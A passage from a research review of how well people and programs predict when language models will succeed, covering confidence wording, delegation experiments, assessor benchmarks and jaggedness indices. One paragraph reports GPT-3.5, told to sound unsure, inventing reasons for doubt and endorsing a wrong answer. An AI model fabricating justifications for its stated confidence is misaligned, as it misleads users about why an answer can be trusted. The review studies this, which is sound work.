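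Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate models. Their evidence is convincing for multiple choice but less so for trivia, because of how they selected the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included a larger share of questions that the model was unsure about than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew its usual accuracy and predicted 85% every time would have had a calibration error of 0.22, worse than the participants' 0.17. For GPT-3.5 on multiple choice, the corresponding accuracies are 63% and 55%, and that 8-point gap is far too small to explain the participants' error of 0.26.

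### Length and tone

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had about nine words and no reasoning, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence was highest for the long version and lowest for the shortest. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, and the statistical test favoured no difference, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped people spot errors.

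Tone also had a strong effect. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". This is useful if the tone reflects the model's actual confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matched results include only ratings of answers whose tone fit the model's confidence: unsure at 65% or less, somewhat sure from there up to 75%, and sure above 75%.

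Steyvers and colleagues chose those cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations. The design could also understate the benefit, because participants saw each tone about equally often whatever the model's confidence, so they had no reason to learn to rely on tone.

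Making a model sound unsure can also change what it claims. One question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When the researchers told it to explain why it wasn't sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, and one short explanation ended by endorsing a different answer. A developer who wants a model to express uncertainty honestly would have to keep it from inventing reasons for doubt.

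Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the overconfident explanations. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to produce them. Or, once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

### Spotting an error and correcting it

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. The models were right on about half of all the questions but only 39% of those where participants chose a different answer, so participants tended to disagree when the model was more likely to be wrong. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the model's answer, even where their doubts were reasonable.

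Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their answers either. It helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to supply better ones. Spotting an error is therefore most useful to someone who can act on it, for example by looking up the answer or asking a colleague. If participants couldn't do this, a test that measured only the accuracy of their final answers would miss the benefit.

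Better wording of a model's confidence helps people only to the extent that the confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a version of GPT-4.1 mini, trained to state its confidence, that reached an AUC of 0.83 on trivia. Gains in discrimination from such training carry over only partly to other subjects. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the AUC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions is typically between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

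### When experts' expectations carry over to models

People can sometimes predict where a model will fail better than the model can. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models and human experts to predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, too recent for the models to have learned the results in training, and the models had no web access. One question was what happens to a beam of cold atoms when the power of the trap that cools them increases.

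The experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own areas. Their accuracy was about 20%, and the models' ranged from 14% to 26%. Experts and models also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave.

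Sehwag and colleagues then sorted the models' results by the experts' ratings. The models did better on questions that the experts considered more feasible and less difficult, even though the experts had rated the questions without seeing the models' answers or trying to predict them.

This pattern probably arose because much of the difficulty lay in the experiments themselves. Anyone who knows the established principles has a good chance of predicting a result that follows from them, but both experts and models have to guess when a result depends on a detail that nobody has measured. Question format may also explain part of the pattern, because models did better on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, and experts may have rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible. Comparing questions of the same format would show how much of the pattern remains.

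The top rating also covers at most a fifth of the questions, if experts were right on 80% of the questions they gave it to, at least 5% of the rest and 20% overall. Experts usually answer these top-rated questions correctly themselves, so a model would have to be very accurate, or much cheaper, to be worth using on them.

Experts can't always tell which of their own judgements are wrong. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts rated their confidence in 384 of their own judgements on a five-point scale. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Familiarity with the subject didn't predict accuracy either. These experts' confidence would therefore be a poor starting point for predicting a model's errors on the same task.

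Even someone who judges the difficulty of questions well will miss failures that have another cause, such as wording. Zhou and colleagues describe a user whose model gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but answers correctly when the same sum is written "3913 + 92 =". A rating of the sum's difficulty would be the same in both cases.

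## Whether stated predictions match how people use AI

People's predictions affect a model's accuracy in use only if people act on them. The 79-task survey can't show whether they do, because it recorded only respondents' beliefs and never gave them a question they could hand to an AI. In experiments published in 2026, people could choose whether to use an AI, and the results only partly support the idea that people follow a deployment threshold.

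### Learning at half speed

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 Americans work on three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on whether a sentence was grammatical (worse than chance), 60% of the time on one-day travel plans and 90% of the time on questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials per task, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

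The researchers compared these beliefs with a Bayesian standard, the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from n imagined earlier trials. Someone who starts at 70% with n = 10 reasons as if she had already seen 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If b₀ is her starting belief, then after r right answers and w wrong ones her belief should be

(n·b₀ + r) / (n + r + w)

One right answer should raise her estimate from 7/10 to 8/11, or 73%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. After all ten grammar questions, with 3 right and 7 wrong, her estimate should be (7 + 3)/20, or 50%, so even a perfect Bayesian would overrate this AI by 20 points.

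Because n differs between people, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. In the model, these two beliefs differ by 1/(n + 1), so a 9-point gap, like the one between 73% and 64%, means n is about 10.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the standard required. At that rate, the person in the example would go from 70% to about 67% after a wrong answer, and would still be near 60% after ten grammar questions.

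The standard depends on participants' forecasts of their own reactions, so the result also suggests that people changed their minds less than they had predicted. Many of those forecasts failed basic checks, such as whether trust would rise more after a right answer than after a wrong one. Only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates passed the strictest version of these checks. Looser versions, some of which filled the gaps with a default n, gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

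"Half speed" is an average that describes few individual reactions well. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next. Those that did change moved about 0.95 times as far as the Bayesian standard required. Looking only at reports that changed favours large movements, so the 0.95 doesn't show that these people were good Bayesians, and Biswas and colleagues don't claim that it does.

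Participants may also leave a number unchanged when their belief has shifted too little to be worth moving the slider. For someone at 90% with n = 10, a right answer should add less than 1 point, while a wrong answer should subtract 8. Participants did change their reports more often when the result was further from what they had expected.

Two thirds of the reports did not change here, even though the evidence came from the same task as the belief. This suggests that a tendency to treat subjects as separate does not fully explain why most random pairs in the 79-task survey produced no change.

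### Beliefs that follow people to the next task

Participants whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time and someone unsure how good it is can reasonably take its record on one task as weak evidence about another.

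It is also unclear how much of the 3 to 4 points comes from experience, because some people trust machines more to begin with. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher, and a trusting person will tend to hold a high belief at the end of one task and the start of the next, whatever happens in between. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the 3 points shrank to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

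That comparison probably understates the effect because it uses only two changes of task per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high belief too, and her starting belief for the third task will then look low compared with her starting belief for the second. The calculation treats this as evidence against carry-over.

The order of the tasks gives better evidence because the researchers chose it, not the participants. Based on the reported slope, people who had just finished the picture questions, where the AI was 90% accurate, began the next task expecting accuracy about 5 points higher than they would have after the grammar questions, where it was 30% accurate. So experience on one task does affect expectations on another, but the effect is small relative to the 60-point difference in accuracy. A survey that always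 presents tasks in the same order would include this effect in its results.

### How strongly belief predicts delegation

People who were more confident in the AI delegated to it more often. The estimates imply that the odds of delegating roughly double when confidence rises from 50% to 90%, so someone who delegated half the time at 50% confidence would delegate about two thirds of the time at 90%.

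This slope is much gentler than a deployment threshold suggests, but people could still be using thresholds. If one person delegates above 60% and another above 85%, the average will rise gradually even though each of them switches abruptly. Participants also stated each belief before they saw the next question, so it couldn't reflect how hard that question looked.

Delegation also depended on the task. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. That difference was bigger than the one between a 50% and a 90% belief. A researcher who knew only what people believed about the AI would have predicted too much delegation on grammar questions or too little on picture questions.

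Part of the reason may be how people rated themselves. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju included both judgements in one model, people delegated more if they believed in the AI and less if they were confident in themselves. They describe belief in the AI as the main driver, but the two effects were similar in size (1.92 and −1.54 on the same scale, each with a standard error of about 0.3), as one would expect if people compare the AI's chances with their own. Respondents to the 79-task survey were never asked whether they could answer the questions themselves.

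These results don't prove that changing someone's belief would change their behaviour. The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy and the order of the tasks, but not the beliefs, and a person who likes AI may both rate it highly and use it a lot. The two papers also differ on whether participants saw the AI's answer before choosing. If they did, their choices partly reflect what they thought of that answer.

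### Paying for a chance to use the tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 Americans watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. They randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones, and used money to measure reliance on the tool.

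Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to make each one with the tool. Success paid $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth. For someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of success, that is $0.30, because a lower bid could miss a price below $0.30 and a higher bid could mean paying more than $0.30.

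| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Belief implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| Three | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| Five | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants who saw more failures clearly bid less. But the success rates they saw differed by 40 points, while the beliefs implied by their bids differed by only 12. The last column is a rough measure of those beliefs, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill, and because people who dislike risk bid less than they think a chance is worth. Neither factor clearly explains why the differences between the groups were so small, but slow updating would.

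Bids were similar whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams, averaging $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that failing an easy problem lowers people's belief in an AI more than failing a hard one, by about 5 percentage points in their experiment. A difference of that size would lower bids by only about 2.5 cents here. Anthis and colleagues estimate the gap at about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so their result is compatible with an effect that large and also with no effect.

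Even a precise null result wouldn't rule out projection. Someone who sees a tool fail only on simple diagrams might judge it as she would a person, conclude that it is hopeless, and bid low on everything. Or she might learn the pattern and bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones. The two reactions would lead people to give the tool different tasks, but an average over all the bids can't separate them well. The researchers made the pattern easy to notice by showing the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty.

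Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends on whether it fails in the ways they expected and on how clearly they can see the pattern in its failures. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it does. The researchers propose testing this with an experiment in which the pattern of failures is harder to see.

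One result suggests a gap between what people say and what they do. Participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful AI is to them fell more after easy failures than after hard ones. This difference was statistically significant, though only just, while the difference in bids was not. Because the result was borderline and the questionnaire was about AI in general, it is weak evidence that surveys and bids disagree.

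### Asking a chatbot for 27 + 56

The gap is larger when some people say how they would do a task and others then do it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 short tasks. The tasks formed 12 pairs, each with an easy and a harder version, such as adding two numbers versus seven, or finding one synonym for "enjoy" versus five.

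In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a GPT-4o chatbot available below the answer box. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to work with or without the chatbot. They compared these people's times and effort ratings with predictions from 600 people, 307 of whom were also among the 1,001.

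| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI, all tasks | 33% | 47% |
| Used AI, easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Used AI, difficult versions | 46% | 57% |
| Average time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Average time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort without AI (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

The gap between predicted and actual use was widest on the easy versions of the tasks. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who had to do it used the chatbot. When Yu and colleagues left out people who used AI for every task or for none, actual use still exceeded predicted use, but the gap was no longer significantly wider on the easy versions.

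The "predictions" are preferences, because the survey asked how people would prefer to do a task. Someone can sincerely prefer to do a sum in her head and still use a chatbot that is in front of her. Sending a single message counted as use, even if the person was only curious or wanted to check an answer. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." The gap between stated preferences and use therefore doesn't measure how badly individuals know themselves, and the study never compared one person's answers with her own behaviour. This hardly matters for a benchmark, because a survey of preferences will misstate use whatever the reason.

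The harm from this mistake depends on what the survey is used for. With equal numbers of easy and difficult tasks, the stated preferences imply that 30% of the tasks given to the AI would be easy (20 of every 66). The actual share was 40% (38 of every 95). If a model gets 99% of the easy tasks right and 80% of the difficult ones, its human-deployed performance would be about 86% according to the survey and 88% in actual use, so the survey's estimate is close. But the survey would have missed nearly all use of the AI for the synonym task, so it would have given almost no weight to failures there.

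### Time saved and habits formed

People predicted their own working time well, but they expected AI to save 56 seconds per task and it saved only about 7.5 seconds. On the easy versions of the tasks, using AI added 10 seconds. Writing the message to the chatbot took longer on average than waiting for the reply and reading it, so a faster model would remove only part of the delay.

Yu and colleagues call much of this use inefficient, which is fair if only time counts. But in the second study, people assigned to use AI reported less effort, and the researchers discarded fewer of their answers as wrong or careless (2.3% against 4.7%). Spending ten more seconds to avoid thinking about a dull, low-paid task isn't obviously a mistake.

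People can also overestimate how much time AI saves on non-trivial tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster but were 19% slower with them. After the trial, the developers still believed the tools had helped. The tools were from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time.

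A wrong belief about time can change which questions a model receives, even if people's beliefs about its accuracy are perfect. Let b be the chance that the AI is right, s the chance that the user would be right on her own, v the value of having a right answer instead of a wrong one, and e the value of the time and effort that the AI saves. Handing over the question is worthwhile when

v(b − s) + e > 0

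Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and the AI has a 95% chance of giving it while the user has a 99% chance. Using the AI then costs her an average of 4 cents in lost accuracy. If her time is worth $12 an hour, the predicted saving of 56 seconds is worth about 19 cents, so she uses the AI. The real saving of 7.5 seconds is worth only 2.5 cents, so she should have answered the question herself. A survey that asked only for b, her estimate of the AI's chance of being right, would record 95% in both cases.

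In the third study, 592 people first completed two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

Yu and colleagues suggest that using AI may make people overrate it and so use it more. But participants gave their opinion about speed after the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Habit alone could also explain the extra use, and one participant wrote that they chose AI because they were "already using the chatbot". If habit is the explanation, two people with the same beliefs about a model may give it different questions because only one of them has just used it.

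### Watching people instead of asking them

Chat logs avoid the problem of stated preferences because they record what people actually delegated to AI. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people donate their chat histories for analysis. Fifty-two participants donated about 140,000 messages, and a language model identified those in which the user asked the AI to make a personal judgement or decision for them, such as whether to quit a job.

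People underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw the results. The study compares people's accounts with their own behaviour, which Yu and colleagues did not do. It concerns past use, which should be easier to describe than future use. But 52 volunteers willing to share their chats may not be typical, and the counts depend on how well a language model can sort the messages.

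Logs are the most direct source available for estimating h(x|f), the share of each question in what people give a model, but they can't show what people kept for themselves or why. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study that measures reliance from recorded workflows, supplemented the recordings with questions. Among users who relied heavily on a tool and knew little about the result, four of seven survey responses came from people who could have done the work themselves and had used the tool out of habit or to save time. Two people who relied on it less said they hadn't known what it could do. These numbers are tiny, but the recordings alone would not have shown that beliefs about the tool limited how much the light users relied on it and had little to do with some heavy users' choices.

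Researchers can also observe what users do after they receive an answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions, since people who rely on a model heavily and rarely check it may be relying on it too much. But logs don't show which answers were right, so someone still has to grade the answers, and many personal questions have no correct answer.

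The most serious limitation is that logs exist only for models people already use. A developer with a new model has logs of the questions people gave its predecessor, which they chose with the predecessor's abilities in mind. If the new model seems more capable, people may bring it harder questions or stop checking its answers. Neither change would appear in the old logs, so the developer would have to run a trial with real users or ask people what they expect.

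## Benchmarks in which a machine predicts success

Asking people what they expect of every new model is slow, and their answers go out of date. A program can instead make thousands of predictions before the public has used the model. It can detect patterns in the model's failures, but users may not notice the same patterns.

### Scoring a model together with its predictor

*PredictaBoard* scores each language model together with an assessor, a separate program trained to predict whether the model will succeed on a given question. The assessor may use the model's internal activity as the model reads the question, but not the model's answer. This rule saves the computation of answering questions the model will probably get wrong, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from affecting the prediction.

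If only the quality of the predictions counted, a model that always failed would win, because its results are perfectly predictable. The benchmark therefore combines prediction with performance. It rejects every question for which the assessor's probability is below some threshold, and measures the model's accuracy on the rest. Raising the threshold step by step gives an accuracy-rejection curve. Here is an invented example with ten questions, ordered by the assessor's probability:

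| Assessor's probability of a right answer | Model's answer | Accuracy if the threshold is set here |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | right | 100% |
| 90% | right | 100% |
| 85% | right | 100% |
| 80% | right | 100% |
| 70% | wrong | 80% |
| 65% | right | 83% |
| 60% | right | 86% |
| 50% | wrong | 75% |
| 40% | right | 78% |
| 20% | wrong | 70% |

The main score is the "predictably valid region", the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. In the example, this region covers 70% of the questions if the user tolerates 20% errors, and 40% if she tolerates 10%.

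The accuracy on accepted questions is human-deployed performance with the assessor replacing the user. Reporting how many questions the pair accepts also shows when accuracy is high only because the pair accepts very few. But the score uses whichever threshold turns out to work on the test questions. A company would have to choose its threshold in advance, so its error rate could be higher.

*PredictaBoard* gives the example of two systems. System A has an accuracy of 0.66, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B has an accuracy of 0.5, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. A constant forecast would score about 0.22 for A and 0.25 for B, so A's assessor reduces the Brier score by 41% and B's reduces it by 88%. B and its assessor do better at error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

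They would not be the better choice at every error tolerance. Someone who could accept a 34% error rate could give A every question, but could give B at most about 76% of them, even with a perfect assessor, because half of B's answers are wrong. The better choice again depends on how serious a mistake is.

### What the assessors could foresee

*PredictaBoard* trained 12 assessors for each of 41 models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. The assessors used only the wording of each question. Most did about as well as chance or a constant forecast, and the best reached an AUC of about 0.7. The best pairs of model and assessor accepted a good share of the questions at an error tolerance of 20%, but far fewer at 10% and almost none below 5%.

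Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on, and different pairs performed best. An assessor trained on exam questions may therefore be of little use to the business owner who wants a model to answer client emails, and she probably doesn't have a large set of graded emails to train another on.

Assessors achieved a high AUC only for fairly accurate models. One likely reason is that a weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, which no assessor can foresee. Among the more predictable models, however, the more accurate ones were slightly harder to predict, so the results don't show that models become more predictable as they improve. All 41 models are from 2024 or earlier.

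The assessor's worst mistakes in predicting GPT-4o, the most accurate model, look like ones a person might make. It gave GPT-4o a 97% chance of working out which mix of two products would give a shop an average markup of 40%, and GPT-4o got it wrong. Most of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong after a confident prediction of success were short, and many seem straightforward. The questions it got right after being given the lowest chances were long and mostly about law or engineering.

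*PredictaBoard* cites an online challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people barely beat random guessing when predicting GPT-4's performance. This suggests that people might do no better than machine assessors. But the challenge used different questions and models, so a fair comparison would need people and assessors to predict the same answers. The *PredictaBoard* team suggests this as future work.

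### Models that predict themselves

A model can also predict its own success. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting everything would earn nothing, while a model that predicted its successes and failures perfectly would average 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and earned more, although its discrimination did not improve.

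A model can earn more just by being more cautious. Suppose it accepts 98% of the contracts it can fulfil and 90% of those it can't. It earns 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.5 × 0.90 = $0.04 per contract. If it raises its threshold and accepts 65% of the contracts it can fulfil and 35% of those it can't, it earns $0.15 per contract, even though it still ranks the contracts in the same order.

These contracts were unusually clear cases, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed. The models would probably find it harder to tell good contracts from bad among ordinary ones. The instructions also included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence, so the experiment tests the models' ability to follow that advice as much as their ability to learn unprompted.

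The models' choices followed a deployment threshold closely, unlike people's choices in the delegation experiments. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each one gave its probability and decision in a single line, which makes consistency easy, and the researchers worked out the thresholds from the decisions afterwards.

In a third experiment, which used longer tasks, ten models tried to fix problems in real software. After each use of a tool, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they got better at telling successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. But their confidence in the other tasks slowly rose too, and this ability fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they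 worked. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions with people's. They cite Cash and colleagues, who found that on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, models predicted their own success about as well as people predicted theirs, or better. But a user has to predict the model's success, not her own, so this result doesn't show whether she should trust the model's forecast over hers.

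### Better questions and a look inside

Some of a model's other ratings of its own work may predict success better than its confidence does. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate several aspects of their work on 38 tasks, including the effort a task took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUC by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on task difficulty and model type. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of seven ratings, including confidence, after seeing the results.

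The models gave most of these ratings after answering, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to use a model. In a separate test on hard tasks, the models could decline a question before attempting it. The table gives their accuracy on the questions they attempted.

| Condition | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer every question | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
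| May decline | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| May decline after considering confidence | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| May decline after considering effort | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| May decline after considering confidence, effort and ability | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% |

Thinking about effort helped Claude more than thinking about confidence, but even in its best condition, it got more than half of its chosen questions wrong. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Gemini's ratings helped predict which questions it would miss, but it didn't use them.

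Researchers can also predict a model's success without relying on what it says about itself. They record its activations (the numbers its network computes) after it reads a question but before it starts to answer, and train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from them whether the answer will be right. On open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also worked on other kinds of factual questions, and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. They worked less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

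This suggests that a model can contain information about its future failures that doesn't appear in its output. Users can't see activations, so they get this information only if the developer builds a way to show it to them.

### Matching a model to a job

Assessors and self-predictions need a specific question, but an organization deciding where to use AI starts with a job and may have no test questions for it. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* by describing models and jobs in terms of the same mental abilities. They compare the approach to predicting a high jump. Knowing that an athlete clears 85% of her jumps is little help in predicting the next one, but knowing that she can clear two metres is enough if you also know the height of the bar.

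To find the heights, the researchers had two language models rate about 19,500 existing benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on each of 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory. The models disagreed too much about two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the rest into eight groups.

They then estimated a model's level, c, on each capability from the questions it got right and wrong. If a question demands level d, the margin is m = c − d. The predicted chance of a right answer is

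1 / (1 + e^(−α) × A)

where A is the average of e^(−m) over the capabilities that the question requires, and α is a constant shared by all the models. This formula makes the weakest capability count most. Suppose α is 0 and a question needs language and planning. A model with a margin of 2 on both has an 88% chance of success, while one with margins of 4 and 0 has only a 66% chance, although its average margin is the same.

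For the jobs, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the capabilities that each activity needed. They were answering questions about their own work, which they know well, and didn't have to guess what a model can do. When a new model comes out, researchers have to repeat only the first half of the process.

The study scores each model's suitability for each activity by averaging its capability levels, weighted by the employees' points. Of six models from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro unsurprisingly came first in all 18 activities, since the other five were older or smaller. The order of the models changed little between activities because employees gave high weights to much the same capabilities in most kinds of work. An overall capability score would have led to nearly the same choice of model, which weakens the case for a detailed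 profile.

The suitability score is also not a probability of success, as Prunty and colleagues stress, so a company can't compare it with a deployment threshold. The employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Proofreading a shop sign and a treaty both depend mainly on language, so they could get the same score even though the treaty is much harder.

The employees' ratings may also reintroduce projection, because they describe what a task demands of a person, and a model may do it another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and remembered procedures while a model may succeed largely by matching patterns. They checked their method on simulated models with known abilities and recovered those abilities well, but the simulation used the same formula as the analysis. They have not yet tested whether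 models with higher suitability scores do better at work.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how far a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. All of them work at Google DeepMind. For each task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ:

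zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. Clipping every score at a limit such as 3 or −3 keeps a single extraordinary ability from dominating. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0.

Their worked example has two tasks, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

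| | Mathematics score | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8%) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

On these figures, Gemini became smoother because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not a measurement of Gemini. With two tasks it could hardly be more than that, because J is then just half the gap between the two z-scores. If a third task had been included on which both models scored −1, the index would have fallen only from 1.41 to 1.35.

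The tests also limit how far apart the z-scores can be. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on the 15-problem competition and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would still have a J of 0.47, despite having no weaknesses for a user to discover. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants. Average adults would score far lower, so using them as the baseline would make Gemini look much more jagged.

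Even a well-built index would not measure unevenness within a task. A model that matches the human average on every task has a J of 0, but it may still fail on questions that most people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard.

### Jaggedness that users perceive

Morris and colleagues also propose comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive. They give no procedure for this, but a dataset of human predictions could provide one. If people expected Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 13 in the mathematics competition and 60% on the puzzles, the z-scores of those expectations would be 1.93 and −0.18, giving a perceived J of 1.06 against the measured 1.50. People would have been nearly right about mathematics and far too optimistic about the puzzles.

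The comparison has to be made task by task, because the perceived index could match the measured one exactly even if people had the two abilities reversed. This would happen if they expected a z-score of −1.02 in mathematics and 1.99 on a version of the puzzles that allowed such a score.

A mismatch can also have causes other than mistaken beliefs. Morris and colleagues mention that users may get worse results than the benchmark because they write poor instructions, and that the benchmark may leave out the tasks they care about. Asking people to predict results on the benchmark's own questions, with the instructions fixed, would isolate the errors in their beliefs.

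### Predictable to a program, opaque to a user

The two kinds of benchmark can give very different results for the same model. The invented Model 2 from the opening example fails only at single-variable calculus. An assessor trained on its graded answers would soon learn to reject those questions. It could accept two thirds of all the questions with no errors, which would be an excellent result on *PredictaBoard*. The user in that example still gets 100 wrong answers because she doesn't know about the gap.

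If the company that supplies the model has the assessor check her questions before the model answers them, her mistaken belief does much less damage. The software could warn her about single-variable questions or route them to another model. A benchmark based only on human predictions would then make the product look more dangerous than it is. It would also fail to distinguish Model 2 from a model that fails on a random third of the questions, even though this remedy works only for Model 2's errors.

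An assessor that only the developer uses does not protect users. When people choose their tasks without its help, the errors they encounter depend on what they expect the model to do well. Of the measures compared here, only human predictions record these expectations. Replacing the respondents with BERT would still require human predictions, because BERT was trained on people's answers.

Even with a good assessor, people decide which questions to ask. Someone who wrongly expects a model to be useless at multivariable calculus will never ask it about the subject, so a warning or routing system cannot help her get the correct answers she misses. A warning also works only if users heed it, so a developer who adds one would need to collect people's predictions again with the warning on the screen.

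## Design choices that decide whether the benchmark is reliable

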